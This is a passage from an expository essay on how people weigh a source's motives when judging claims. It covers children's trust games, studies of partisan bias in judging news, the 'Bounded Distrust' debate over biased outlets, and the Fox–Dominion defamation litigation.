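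Michael's listeners had nothing at stake. In *Why should I trust you?* (Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2018), 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds could each win a sticker by guessing which of two boxes held a ball. Some children played with a partner, who also won a sticker if the child guessed right. The others played against a competitor, who won one only if the child guessed wrong. After some practice rounds without hints, a puppet took over as the other player and saw where the experimenter hid the ball. When the experimenter left the room, the puppet named the wrong box in a whisper to the child, who then chose in private. The puppet gave another hint in the next round.

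| Children who ignored the hint | Puppet was a partner | Puppet was a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds, first hint | 0 of 24 | 6 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds, first hint | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Five-year-olds, second hint | 13 of 24 | 20 of 23 |
| Seven-year-olds, second hint | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Almost every child believed the puppet at first when it was a partner, but some doubted it when it was a competitor, so at least some children had considered its interests without prompting. Still, most of the five-year-olds and just over half of the seven-year-olds believed a competitor that stood to gain by misleading them. They knew what the puppet stood to gain, because the experimenters had asked them about the prizes beforehand and excluded those who could not answer.

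Seven-year-olds did much better in an earlier experiment by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini, where almost all chose the box that an adult competitor had not pointed to. Giving hints was part of the game's rules, and the children knew that a hint might be false. Stengelin and colleagues think this may have made the children wary. If so, children of that age can reason about motives but don't think to do it until something makes them suspicious. That fits Levine's view that people believe by default. It also suggests that the adults in the credit card experiment, who had just read an explanation of referral bonuses, would have been less wary if a friend had simply mentioned a card.

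One false hint affected the children more than the puppet's interests did. By the second round, most children ignored the puppet whether it was a partner or a competitor. One seven-year-old ignored the competitor's first hint but followed its second, because she thought the puppet had guessed she would ignore it again.

Some children also saw deceit where there was no motive for it. When asked about the false hints afterwards, 21 of the 22 seven-year-olds who had played against a competitor said it had meant to trick them. Of the 23 who had played with a partner, 11 said the same, even though the partner lost a sticker whenever the child did. Most of the others could not say why their partner had been wrong. Mills and Keil's six-year-olds had called such errors mistakes, but that was one of the answers they were given to choose from.

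Doubting a competitor is sensible only if competitors often lie. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, studied both doubting and lying in a game. The Hai||om are former hunter-gatherers in northern Namibia who expect people to share what they have with anyone who asks. The researchers paired 64 children aged four to eight with others they knew well. The children took turns giving hints about where some sweets were and guessing the location. They ignored hints more often when competing than when cooperating. But children giving hints seldom lied, and were not significantly more likely to lie when competing. Those who lied were slightly more likely than the others to distrust the hints they received. The children would have won more sweets in this game if they had believed their competitors.

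## Studies of how readers judge political and other news

The children in these games knew who would win a sticker or a sweet by misleading them. Newspaper readers have to work out who might gain from a report, and often they won't bother. But they can easily suspect that somebody gains from a political report. If people doubt claims because of the motives behind them, they should doubt political news more than news about medicine or history.

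Pfänder and Altay combined the results of 67 articles on how people judge news. The articles contained 303 measurements from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who rated the accuracy of true and false stories. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the true stories averaged 0.60 and the false ones 0.36, so discernment was 0.24. The average error was 0.40 on true stories and 0.36 on false ones, so the scepticism bias was 0.04.

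These are raw averages. To combine studies that used different scales, Pfänder and Altay measured everything in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. Discernment was 1.12, which is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average true story would score higher than about 87 per cent of the false ones. The scepticism bias was only 0.32. About 59 per cent of the participants whose individual answers they could examine leaned towards scepticism.

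### Political news and other news

Participants doubted political news hardly any more than other news, but other differences between stories mattered a good deal:

| Comparison | Difference in scepticism bias |
|---|---|
| Political news, compared with news about Covid-19 | +0.03 |
| Other news, compared with news about Covid-19 | −0.02 |
| Headlines with a picture and introductory text, compared with plain headlines | +0.33 |
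| Discordant political news, compared with concordant | +0.78 |

The differences between topics are too small to distinguish from chance. People were slightly worse at telling true political stories from false ones, by 0.26, but that result is borderline statistically significant.

The comparison between topics is weak evidence, however, because topics mostly differed between studies that also had different participants, headlines and ways of presenting them. Adding a picture and introductory text went with a much bigger change in scepticism than changing the topic did, so differences in presentation could easily hide an effect of the topic.

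People could also have reasons to invent the "other" stories. These included stories about health, cancer, economics and military matters, and someone selling a cancer cure has as strong a motive to deceive as any politician. A fair test would need claims that nobody has a reason to fabricate, such as the length of a bridge. Researchers were unlikely to find false claims of this kind because they took most of their false stories from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which seldom check a claim unless somebody cares whether it is true.

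In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines as news outlets published them, and participants judged the headlines shortly afterwards. These 10,170 participants, all American, were worse than average at telling true news from false and leaned towards belief. The general lean towards scepticism may therefore depend on which false stories researchers choose.

### News that favours one side

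Political news includes both stories people like and stories they don't, which is a more basic problem with asking whether people doubt it. In 31 of the samples that Pfänder and Altay combined, people rated stories that favoured their own side and stories that favoured the other. The scepticism bias was 0.58 for stories that favoured the other side and −0.20 for stories that favoured their own, though the −0.20 was not clearly different from zero. This is better evidence than the comparison between topics, because the same people usually rated both kinds of story. They told true stories from false ones about equally well in each case, but were more likely to call a story false if it went against their side, whether or not it was true.

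On average, these participants showed no extra doubt about stories that suited them. A general wariness of political motives would not produce this pattern, because it would also make readers doubt a friendly newspaper that called the housing policy a triumph.

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, compared the influence of politics with the influence of truth. Before the American presidential election of 2020, they showed supporters and opponents of Donald Trump a mixture of real headlines and fake ones that the researchers had written themselves. Participants rated how likely the events were to be true, from 1 to 5. The statistical model that Schwalbe and colleagues fitted to the larger of their two samples implies these average ratings:

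| | Favours the reader's side | Goes against the reader's side |
|---|---|---|
| **Real headline** | 3.58 | 2.32 |
| **Fake headline** | 2.96 | 1.90 |

People found fake headlines that suited them more believable than real ones that didn't. Whether a headline suited them had 2.2 times as much effect on their ratings as whether it was true, and more than three times as much effect on whether they said they would share it. The effect on ratings was slightly larger for real headlines than for fake ones, so people were a little more prone to doubt true headlines that didn't suit them than to believe false ones that did.

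According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, a 2021 review reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that truth mattered more than four times as much as politics. Both could be right, because the ratio depends on the headlines used, so neither result can be applied to news in general. Readers will reject absurd fake headlines even when the headlines favour their own side, which will make truth seem to matter a great deal. Politics will seem to matter more if every headline is about Trump and an election is weeks away.

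People also favor claims that fit their views outside politics, but less strongly. In *Non-Polarizing Science Headlines Mitigate the Truth Effect*, Michel and Sebrechts (2025) report that people's accuracy ratings for uncontroversial science headlines varied with how well the headlines seemed to fit their views.

### Three explanations for the same answers

Suppose a government supporter and an opponent read in the same newspaper that the government's housing policy has failed. Afterwards, the supporter thinks it 63 per cent likely that the policy failed, and the opponent thinks it 90 per cent likely. They may have started with different beliefs about the policy, they may have different opinions of the newspaper's motives, or the supporter may not want the report to be true.

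Bayes' rule, which multiplies a reader's prior odds by a likelihood ratio, shows why their answers cannot settle which it is. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, represents wishful thinking by adding a further multiplier, as though the reader had received an extra piece of evidence for whatever she wants to believe. With suitable numbers, all three explanations produce the same pair of beliefs:

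| What differs between the readers | Supporter's odds that the policy failed | Opponent's odds that the policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Their prior beliefs | 3/7 × 4 = 1.7, or 63% | 7/3 × 4 = 9.3, or 90% |
| Their view of the newspaper's motives | 1 × 1.7 = 1.7, or 63% | 1 × 9.3 = 9.3, or 90% |
| What they want to be true | 1 × 4 × 3/7 = 1.7, or 63% | 1 × 4 × 7/3 = 9.3, or 90% |

In the top row, both readers trust the newspaper equally and reason correctly, but the supporter first thought failure 30 per cent likely and the opponent thought it 70 per cent likely. In the middle row, both began undecided, but the supporter suspects the newspaper would have printed the story almost as readily if it were false. In the bottom row, both began undecided and trust the newspaper equally, but each leans towards the conclusion she prefers.

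Asking the supporter whether she trusts the newspaper would not help much. If she had good reason to think the policy was working, a report that it had failed should lower her opinion of the newspaper, just as a reading of 50 degrees Celsius on a mild day should lower her opinion of a thermometer. She would then sincerely say that she distrusted the newspaper, but her distrust would result from her doubt about the report rather than cause it.

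Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard kinds of experiment have this problem. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but tell some people that the methods led to a conclusion they would like and others that they led to one they would dislike. People often think less of the methods when they dislike the conclusion. But the conclusion may also surprise them, and a surprising result is a legitimate reason to question a method.

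In the other design, researchers attribute identical information to a politician or party that participants support or to one they oppose. This changes what people want to believe, but it can also change how honest or well informed they think the source is. Randomly assigning the versions doesn't solve the problem, because the version itself changes several things at once. Tappin and colleagues say such designs violate the "excludability assumption", which here requires that the version people see affect their reasoning only through their political motivation.

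Changes in trust make it harder to isolate wishful thinking, but they are what researchers need to measure to learn whether people respond to a speaker's motives. However, people can also infer the speaker's competence, values and whose side the speaker is on from a party's name.

### News with no information in it

Thaler removed prior beliefs and the source's motives from the comparison. He asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, nine of them on politically charged topics such as crime, climate change, racial discrimination and gun laws. For each question, participants gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

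Suppose a woman guesses that a policy has produced 40,000 homes, and she thinks the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then receives a message that the true number is higher. The message comes either from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is that True News sent it. Given her beliefs, she should expect each source to say "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it.

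A perfectly rational participant would therefore give the same answer whether the message said "higher" or "lower", but Thaler's participants thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and wider among stronger partisans, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later. People trusted messages on neutral topics less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones.

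Suspicion of motives cannot explain this, because True News and Fake News were only labels for two rules, one that always gave the right answer and one that always gave the wrong one. Prior beliefs can't explain it either, because each message compared the truth with the participant's own best guess. The obvious remaining explanation is wishful thinking.

The effect was fairly small, though. Near 50 per cent, a nine-point gap means that a welcome message multiplied a participant's odds by about 1.2 and an unwelcome one divided them by the same amount. The supporter and the opponent of the housing policy needed a factor of about 2.3. Real political news also contains information, so much of the disagreement about it may still come from what people already believe or whom they trust. Some of those beliefs may have come from earlier wishful thinking. On the political topics, Thaler's participants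 put more trust in false messages that reinforced their mistakes than in true messages that corrected them.

### Team Spain and Team Greece

Another way to deal with prior beliefs is to assign people to new groups. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a bogus personality test and were told that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had assigned them at random. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

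Chance decided who joined Team Spain and who joined Team Greece, so members of one team knew no more about Spain than members of the other. But people accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team. Pfänder and Altay found the same pattern for political news, but years of reading partisan newspapers can't explain it in teams formed by chance.

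The experiment shows that taking a side is enough to make people favour one set of claims, but it does not show how much of the difference between real partisans comes from this. Wishful thinking might be stronger in politics, because people care more about their party than about a team they joined a few minutes ago. Differences in knowledge would also matter more, because real partisans have heard very different things about their leaders.

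Bertram Gawronski, who took part in this study, had earlier favoured a less emotional explanation. Nordot's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* quotes him attributing partisan differences to "overconfidence and a failure to recognize the limits of one's knowledge". Both explanations could apply. A woman who overestimates how much she knows about housing will reject a contrary report too quickly, even if she doesn't care whether the policy worked.

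Familiarity can have a similar effect. *Educated but easily fooled?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a review of individual answers from 31 American experiments with 11,561 people. The review found that the strongest influence on whether people believed a headline was whether they remembered seeing it before. Someone who reads only newspapers that favour their political side will have seen more headlines that favour it, and may believe them partly for that reason.

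The same review found that more analytical people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but were also more biased towards their own side. The researchers call this "motivated reflection", meaning that people use their reasoning ability to protect what they already believe. But analytical people might instead just check new claims against their existing beliefs more consistently. If those beliefs are partisan, this would widen the gap between the sides even if nobody were trying to protect their beliefs. These explanations are hard to separate using the review's data, because the participants already had political beliefs when they were tested.

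### Ignoring a motive when the conclusion hurts

A reader's wishes may also affect whether she thinks about a source's motives. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* with a game in which one player could be vague but couldn't lie.

A Receiver had to guess a rank from 1 to 5, and earned more the closer the guess was. A Sender knew the rank and told the Receiver a range that had to include it. In one version, the Sender earned more if the Receiver guessed a low number, so a Sender who saw a 1 did best to say so. A Sender who said "between 1 and 3" was probably hiding a 3, since a Sender with a 1 or a 2 could have named a range that excluded 3, so the sceptical guess was 3. The same reasoning applies to advertisements. If a biscuit is advertised as having at least half organic ingredients, the share is probably about half, because the maker would have claimed more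 if it could.

For some Receivers the rank was an arbitrary number, while for others it was how they ranked against four other people in an intelligence test, with 1 the best. The Sender's motive and the reward for guessing correctly were the same in both cases, but in the second a sceptical Receiver had to conclude that he had done badly.

Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 for the most trusting to 1 for the most sceptical, so a Receiver who ignored the Sender's motive and picked the middle of the range would score 0.5. Receivers averaged about 0.58 when the rank meant nothing and 0.47 when it measured their intelligence. For the message "between 1 and 3", those averages correspond to guesses of about 2.2 and 1.9. When the researchers reversed the Sender's motive, so that scepticism led to a flattering conclusion, Receivers were not significantly more sceptical than about a meaningless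 rank. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that Receivers may already have been reasoning as well as they could.

Even with nothing personal at stake, Receivers took much less account of the Sender's motive than they should have, and they took hardly any when the truth might hurt. The same could happen with political claims. A government supporter who would doubt a broadband company's promise of speeds "up to" some impressive figure may hear a minister promise "up to 50,000 homes" and think of 50,000. She knows that ministers like to sound successful, but she doesn't conclude that the real number may be lower.

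This experiment did not involve politics, and senders in real life can lie as well as be vague. Compared with a neutral subject, Receivers were too trusting of flattering messages, whereas Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted discordant news too much but did not clearly believe concordant news too much. Pfänder and Altay had no neutral stories for comparison within the news studies, however, and recommend including some in future.

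### Changing the outlet and paying for correct answers

A news outlet's name is a clue to its motives, so some researchers have kept the headline the same and changed the outlet. The American Technion Society's *Partisan Headlines Win Trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which Mor Naaman and colleagues showed 400 Americans left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political headlines, attributing each at random to Fox News, which leans right, or the New York Times, which leans left. Participants were more likely to call a headline true if it agreed with their politics, but the outlet made no difference.

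That is surprising if readers think about motives. Fox News has less reason than the New York Times to run a story that embarrasses a Republican president, so a reader who considered this would find the story more credible on Fox, just as listeners found a criminal more credible when he argued for stronger prosecutors. Participants may have paid little attention to the logo, or may have assumed that a respectable outlet would not invent a story. Four hundred people are also too few to rule out a small effect. But Pfänder and Altay also found no significant difference in scepticism between studies that showed a story's source and studies that left it out.

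Naaman and colleagues also offered some participants a small payment for correct answers. Those participants gave fewer answers that simply matched their politics, and those on the right in particular accepted left-leaning headlines more often. The researchers concluded that unpaid participants did not always say what they believed. A right-leaning reader, for example, might call an unflattering story about Trump false while privately thinking it was true.

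However, payment may do more than make people honest. Someone who can earn money may think harder about the headline, so her answer may reflect what she believes after some thought rather than her first belief. She may also distrust mainstream newspapers but guess that the researchers will agree with them, and answer accordingly. The drop in partisan answers therefore shows that stated doubt is partly flexible, but it may overstate how much of that doubt was insincere.

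Some of this partisan bias is certainly sincere. Thaler paid participants for accurate answers and still found the nine-point gap. Favouring their own party's messages could only cost them money, so they should have set their politics aside if they were able to.

Reins and Wiegmann, in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, asked partisans whether political figures who had misled the public were lying. Across two experiments with 1,040 people, participants' answers depended little on whether the figure belonged to their own party. This suggests that people do not apply a completely different standard of honesty to their own side. But the figures had set out to mislead, so participants had little need to guess at their motives. A headline leaves much more room for suspicion, because readers have to decide whether anyone is misleading them.

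### Changing only the motive

To test whether readers respond to a source's motives, an experimenter would have to change the motive while keeping the claim and the reader's political side the same. Suppose supporters and opponents of a government all read the same report, which finds that the government's housing policy missed its target by 12,000 homes. The author's qualifications and methods are the same in every version. Some readers learn that the opposition will pay her a bonus if the report embarrasses the government. Others learn that the government will pay her a bonus if the report makes the policy look good. The rest learn that she works for a foreign university and earns the same whatever she finds.

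| What readers go by | Supporters of the government | Opponents of the government |
|---|---|---|
| The author's motive | Believe her least if the opposition pays and most if the government pays | Believe her least if the opposition pays and most if the government pays |
| Only prior beliefs or wishes | Doubt her equally whoever pays | Believe her equally whoever pays |
| The author's motive, but only when it helps their side | Doubt her more if the opposition pays | Take little notice of who pays |

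Other participants would have to read that the policy had beaten its target. Among people who use motives selectively, the pattern would then reverse, with opponents seizing on a bonus from the government and supporters overlooking it. The experimenter should also pay participants for correct answers. Including a dull subject, such as the length of a bridge, would show how much a bonus matters when nobody has a side.

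This design cannot separate the effects of prior beliefs from those of wishes, since either would lead readers to ignore the bonus. Thaler's uninformative messages and the random teams are better for that. But this design would show whether readers trust the foreign statistician more than a partisan, and whether this holds for readers who dislike her findings.

Recent experiments have included most of the conditions needed to test whether people use a speaker's incentive as an excuse to doubt unwelcome political claims, but have not combined them. The credit card experiment varied the adviser's bonus while keeping the advice the same, but its participants had no political side. Hagenbach and Saucet varied both what the Sender wanted and what the Receiver wanted to believe, but the subject was intelligence. Hubeny and colleagues randomly assigned people to a side, but did not include a paid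 advocate. One could easily be added by having members of Team Spain read a claim about Nobel Prizes from someone who earns a bonus for praising Greece, and another from someone who earns the same bonus for praising Spain. If they discounted only the claim praising Greece, they would be using the bonus as an excuse to doubt a claim they disliked.

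## Believing a biased news outlet on some facts but not others

In an experiment, someone who earns a bonus for praising Greece keeps the money even if what she says is false. A news organisation that invents a story may gain viewers but risks being caught. A viewer who can judge that risk may reasonably believe a biased outlet on some matters and doubt it on others.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Bounded Distrust*, imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News but sees it report that a gunman has shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running and screaming. Alexander, who is such a liberal himself, would believe the report. He would also believe Fox if it then showed the police announcing the arrest of a Saudi immigrant. Fox slants its coverage, he argues, but it does not stage shootings or fake police press conferences. Crossing some lines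 only brings an outlet more complaints from its existing critics, but crossing others causes a giant scandal and might force it to close.

The arrest is a better test of this argument than the shooting. Fox opposes gun control, so a mass shooting is an awkward story for it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) points out in *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to Alexander. But a channel that wants its viewers to fear Islamic terrorism would gain from a Saudi suspect. The viewer can see this motive to deceive and believes the report anyway. When people say that nobody has an incentive to fabricate a claim, they may mean that nobody would gain from it, or that somebody would gain but not enough to justify the risk.

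### The price of exposure

An outlet that cares only about its own profit will invent a story if:

gain > chance of exposure × penalty

The penalty includes lost viewers and advertisers as well as damages in court. Suppose a channel is considering three stories:

| Story | Gain | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented shooting at a stadium | $1 million | Almost 100% | $100 million | About $100 million |
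| A misleading tale about a dead president | $10,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| A false claim that a housing policy failed | $50,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |

The invented shooting has by far the largest potential gain, but it is the only one of the three that would leave the outlet worse off on average. Thousands of spectators would know that nobody had fired a shot, and the outlet would benefit only if the chance of exposure were below 1 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a viewer can't judge a report by the outlet's motive alone.

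The penalty for a falsehood also need not match the harm it does. Alexander assumes that Fox, like most of the press, helped spread the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That claim did far more damage than a report of one imaginary shooting would, and the outlets survived it.

Alexander's example for conservatives is the Washington Post, which published an article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx and admired his theories. The article said Lincoln almost certainly read Marx regularly, because he read a newspaper that printed Marx's work. It also cited a message in which an ambassador thanked Marx's organisation, but Alexander says this message was little more than a form letter. A few people wrote rebuttals, and then everyone forgot about the article. The Post also reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 presidential election. Alexander thinks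 a conservative who has learned to distrust the Post can still believe this, because every major institution examined the election, while hardly anyone examined the Lincoln story.

Mowshowitz thinks the two articles follow the same low standard. The election article compared 473 questionable ballots, which the Associated Press had found in six states, with all 25.6 million votes cast there, and he complains that this implied that every vote had been checked. He is still very confident that there was no significant fraud. After losing, Donald Trump kept promising evidence but never produced it, and reviews by his own allies in several states supported the results.

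This argument is stronger than Alexander's because it doesn't require trusting the Post. Scrutiny is likely to expose wrongdoing only if some of the people looking want to find it. If everyone who examined the election had wanted Trump to lose, their failure to find fraud would have been much weaker evidence that there was none.

### True facts and false impressions

The Post's article on Lincoln contained few statements that were literally false. In a later essay, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, Alexander argues that this is normal. He says outlets seldom make up facts and usually mislead people by choosing true ones and leaving out context.

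One of his examples is a Fox headline reporting that Senator Rand Paul claimed there was statistical fraud in states Trump had lost. Paul did claim this, relying on a blog that had noticed a sudden jump in votes for Joe Biden in Wisconsin in the middle of the night. The jump did happen, probably because Milwaukee reported all its absentee ballots at once. The blog wrongly took it as evidence of fraud, Paul repeated the claim, and Fox reported what Paul said, so a reader could come to believe the election was stolen even though nobody had made anything up.

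Before the Iraq war, the New York Times reported that an Iraqi defector said he had worked on secret weapons facilities. If Alexander is right, a reader could safely conclude that the defector had said so, but not that the facilities existed. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar distinction in a 2020 Econlib post. He believes journalists when they report that a riot is happening, that a politician said certain words or that a court convicted someone. He distrusts them on what caused an event, what it means and whether it matters, most of all when those questions are political. By his rule, someone reading about the housing policy should believe that it missed its target by 12,000 homes and decide for herself whether it failed.

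Alexander's evidence is a set of articles that he found by searching or that readers sent him as examples of outright lies. This is a fairly hard test because the readers were trying to prove him wrong, but he judged their examples himself. He is too generous to the outlet in at least one case. Alex Jones's conspiracy website, Infowars, claimed that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Alexander points out that one of its articles relied on a real FBI report, which listed no murders in the town that year because the state police had handled the case. But the $965 million defamation verdict that one reader mentioned was also for calling the bereaved parents actors, which the FBI report did not support.

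### Lines that move

A viewer also has to know which kinds of false claims an outlet will make and which it won't. Alexander describes Soviet citizens who heard the government announce a good harvest, noticed that it had not said "glorious", and prepared for famine. The announcement was informative to anyone who knew how to interpret it, just as listeners in the cheap-talk model can learn something from a biased speaker. People who took it literally went hungry, and then disbelieved the government even in a year when the harvest really was glorious. Alexander accepts that such rules are hard to work out, and that people who can't do it may be safer trusting nobody.

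He also says of the lines Fox won't cross that "we all know where they are". Mowshowitz replies that he doesn't know. He thinks the lines have moved in the past five years and were different again thirty years ago, and that people who feel certain about them often disagree with each other. He would believe Fox about the shooting even without footage. If MSNBC, a left-leaning channel with more reason to report mass shootings, reported it without footage, he would think the story about 95 per cent likely to be true, and would check if his life depended on it.

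The more firmly viewers trust an outlet never to invent a certain kind of story, the more it could gain by inventing one once, because they would believe it. Mowshowitz borrows the poker phrase "One Time" for a moment so important that a player will sacrifice a reputation he can't get back. An outlet that thought an election or a war depended on one story might fabricate that story despite a ruinous penalty. On this view, viewers should be most careful with a normally reliable source when it has the most at stake.

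Mowshowitz's claim that standards have collapsed is harder to assess. His main evidence is a list of official statements about Covid-19 that changed, such as those on whether masks work. He admits that new information explains some of the changes, and he doesn't count how often officials or journalists stated falsehoods in earlier decades. His more modest point, that an outlet that showed restraint in the past may not do so in the future, doesn't depend on whether standards have collapsed.

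People may also draw the line between what an outlet would and wouldn't fabricate to suit their own side. Readers are quicker to call news false when it conflicts with their politics, so a liberal and a conservative could both practise bounded distrust and still disagree about which channel would never fake an arrest. Mowshowitz observes that a viewer's opinions on policy don't affect whether Fox is telling the truth.

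### Who vouches for the source

Many people will rely on somebody else to tell them which claims a biased source wouldn't lie about. Some of Alexander's critics object that this person may have interests too. They start from conflict theory, which Alexander, in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, defines as the belief that political disagreements come from material conflict. If a ministry announces a good harvest and a neighbour says the ministry wouldn't lie about that, he may be good at reading official statements, or he may be a party member who benefits when people believe them. Alexander largely attributes the difference between people who trust an authority and people who don't to skill, while the critics say it may depend on whose side they are on.

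The objection is sound as a warning, but a person can understand how a source misleads people without helping it do so. An honest police officer can recognise a hinted bribe as well as a corrupt one can. The listener has to ask what the neighbour would gain or lose by misleading her, as she already does with the ministry. She should give more weight to a neighbour who dislikes the government and still believes its harvest figures, just as the reviews by Trump's allies are better evidence of a fair election than an article in the Post.

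### Mistakes on familiar subjects

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) thought people should trust newspapers much less than they do, even on subjects where nobody has a reason to lie. In a speech, he described a reader who reads a newspaper story about a subject he knows well, finds it full of errors, and then believes the same newspaper's foreign news, such as its coverage of Palestine. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

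He was right that such errors are evidence about the rest of the newspaper. Suppose a reader thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be careful, getting 5 per cent of its articles badly wrong, or careless, getting 40 per cent badly wrong. She should expect 22.5 per cent of its articles to be badly wrong. A careless newspaper is eight times as likely to get an article badly wrong, so after finding one such article she should put the odds at 8 to 1 that hers is careless, and expect about 36 per cent of its other articles to be badly wrong.

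That is a real loss of trust, but she should still expect nearly two thirds of the other articles to be sound. Crichton drew a much stronger conclusion, that the rest of the newspaper was almost certainly not worth reading. The calculation also assumes that a newspaper is equally careless about everything. A reporter who misunderstands particle physics may still be able to copy the length of a bridge from the builders' press release.

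Crichton's own example suggests that readers should doubt a journalist's explanations more than the basic facts reported. He called the worst articles "wet streets cause rain" stories because they reverse cause and effect. In such a story, the streets are wet and it did rain, and the journalist is wrong only about which caused the other. Someone who found many errors of this kind would have good reason to adopt Caplan's rule but little reason to doubt a report that it rained.

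Crichton said that only amnesia could explain people's behaviour. He offered no evidence that readers forget. He had said at the start of the speech that he would give his views without factual support, in imitation of the pundits he was mocking. Perhaps readers remember the errors but assume that foreign correspondents know more about foreign affairs than general reporters know about physics.

### Fox News and the voting machines

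A defamation case against Fox tests how well the fear of exposure deters false reporting. After Trump lost the 2020 election, he attacked Fox and urged his supporters to watch rival channels such as Newsmax, according to Michigan Public (2025). Fox then repeatedly gave airtime to Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani, two lawyers who said that fraud had cost Trump the election.

Dominion Voting Systems, which made voting machines, sued Fox News over twenty broadcasts. Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court summarized the complaint in *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023). Dominion said the broadcasts had accused it of rigging the election, using an algorithm to change vote totals, having origins in Venezuela and paying kickbacks to officials. It also said that Fox's hosts knew their guests would make false statements and had endorsed those statements. Davis ruled that it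 was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the statements about Dominion were true (Fortune, 2023).

Many Fox executives and hosts did not believe the claims at the time. Michigan Public's *Fox News headed for trial, again, over 2020 election fraud claims* (2025) says the network let guests spread them because it wanted to win back Trump's supporters. Davis left it to a jury to decide whether Fox had acted with actual malice, which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle on the eve of the trial, so no jury decided the question. Fox acknowledged the court's ruling that certain claims were false but did not admit any error.

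Alexander could say that Fox invented nothing, since the accusations came from its guests. A viewer who followed Caplan's rule would have concluded only that Powell had made them. But hosts at times appeared to agree with her, and Davis barred Fox from arguing that it had neutrally reported newsworthy claims or that the statements were opinion, according to Axios' *Dominion gets ruling to take Fox News to trial* (2023). Fox either did not know where the line was or thought it worth crossing. An ordinary viewer can hardly be sure where the line is if a network with its own legal department can make a mistake that costs $787.5 million.

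The prospect of a penalty clearly did not stop the broadcasts. A penalty deters an outlet only if the outlet expects to pay it. Suppose Fox's managers had foreseen the exact sum in November 2020 but thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty would have been about $39 million, and they might have expected to lose more than that if Trump's supporters switched channels. The gain from a lie includes the losses an outlet avoids by not telling the truth. According to Mediaite's *Court Grants Fox News Additional Discovery in Smartmatic Case*, the Fox host Jesse Watters texted a colleague in December 2020 about "how incredible our ratings would be" if Fox fully backed the campaign to overturn the result. Watters later testified that he had never believed the claims about voting machines.

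Viewers had reason to be sceptical even without seeing these messages. Trump had said for months that he could lose only through fraud, and Chris Stirewalt, then Fox's politics editor, testified that everyone in the business knew Trump would claim fraud if he lost. Because he would have made the claim after any loss, it was essentially no evidence of fraud (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

### The lawsuits since 2023

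Smartmatic, another voting technology company, sued Fox for $2.7 billion in 2021 over its broadcasts about the 2020 election. The Washington Examiner's *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court allowed Fox in May 2026 to gather evidence about a federal bribery case against Smartmatic. Fox wants to show that Smartmatic's own legal troubles, rather than Fox's broadcasts, hurt the company's business. The court refused to pause the lawsuit, which was still unresolved at that point. Newsmax settled a separate election case with Smartmatic for $40 million.

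According to ABC News' *Voting machine company drops $1B defamation suit against Mike Lindell* (2026), a jury ordered Lindell, who runs the bedding company MyPillow, to pay $2.3 million in 2025 for defaming a former Dominion director, and a judge found that he had also defamed Smartmatic. But Dominion dropped its own $1.3 billion suit against him in June 2026, eight months after a former Republican election official bought the company. Lindell wondered aloud whether Fox should have held out instead of settling.

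Nobody can count the false stories that outlets dropped for fear of a lawsuit, so it is hard to know how much these cases have changed what outlets broadcast. One of Alexander's readers suspected that Infowars became more careful after the Sandy Hook verdict. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing Infowars' output before and after the verdict.

The cases do show which falsehoods can lead to damages. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that Patrick Byrne, the former head of the retailer Overstock, was not liable to a former Dominion executive over a film Byrne had financed about the election. Johnson (2026) reports in *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart* that the case failed over actual malice. Where that standard applies, a person who spreads a falsehood he sincerely believes may owe no damages, so the law discourages lying more than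 error. Defamation law also needs a victim with a reputation to defend and the money and will to sue. Dominion had all of these until it changed hands. Lincoln is dead and cannot sue, and a housing policy has no reputation that a court would protect. If a newspaper falsely reports that the policy has failed, only its rivals and readers can penalize it.

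## How courts and historians use the absence of a motive

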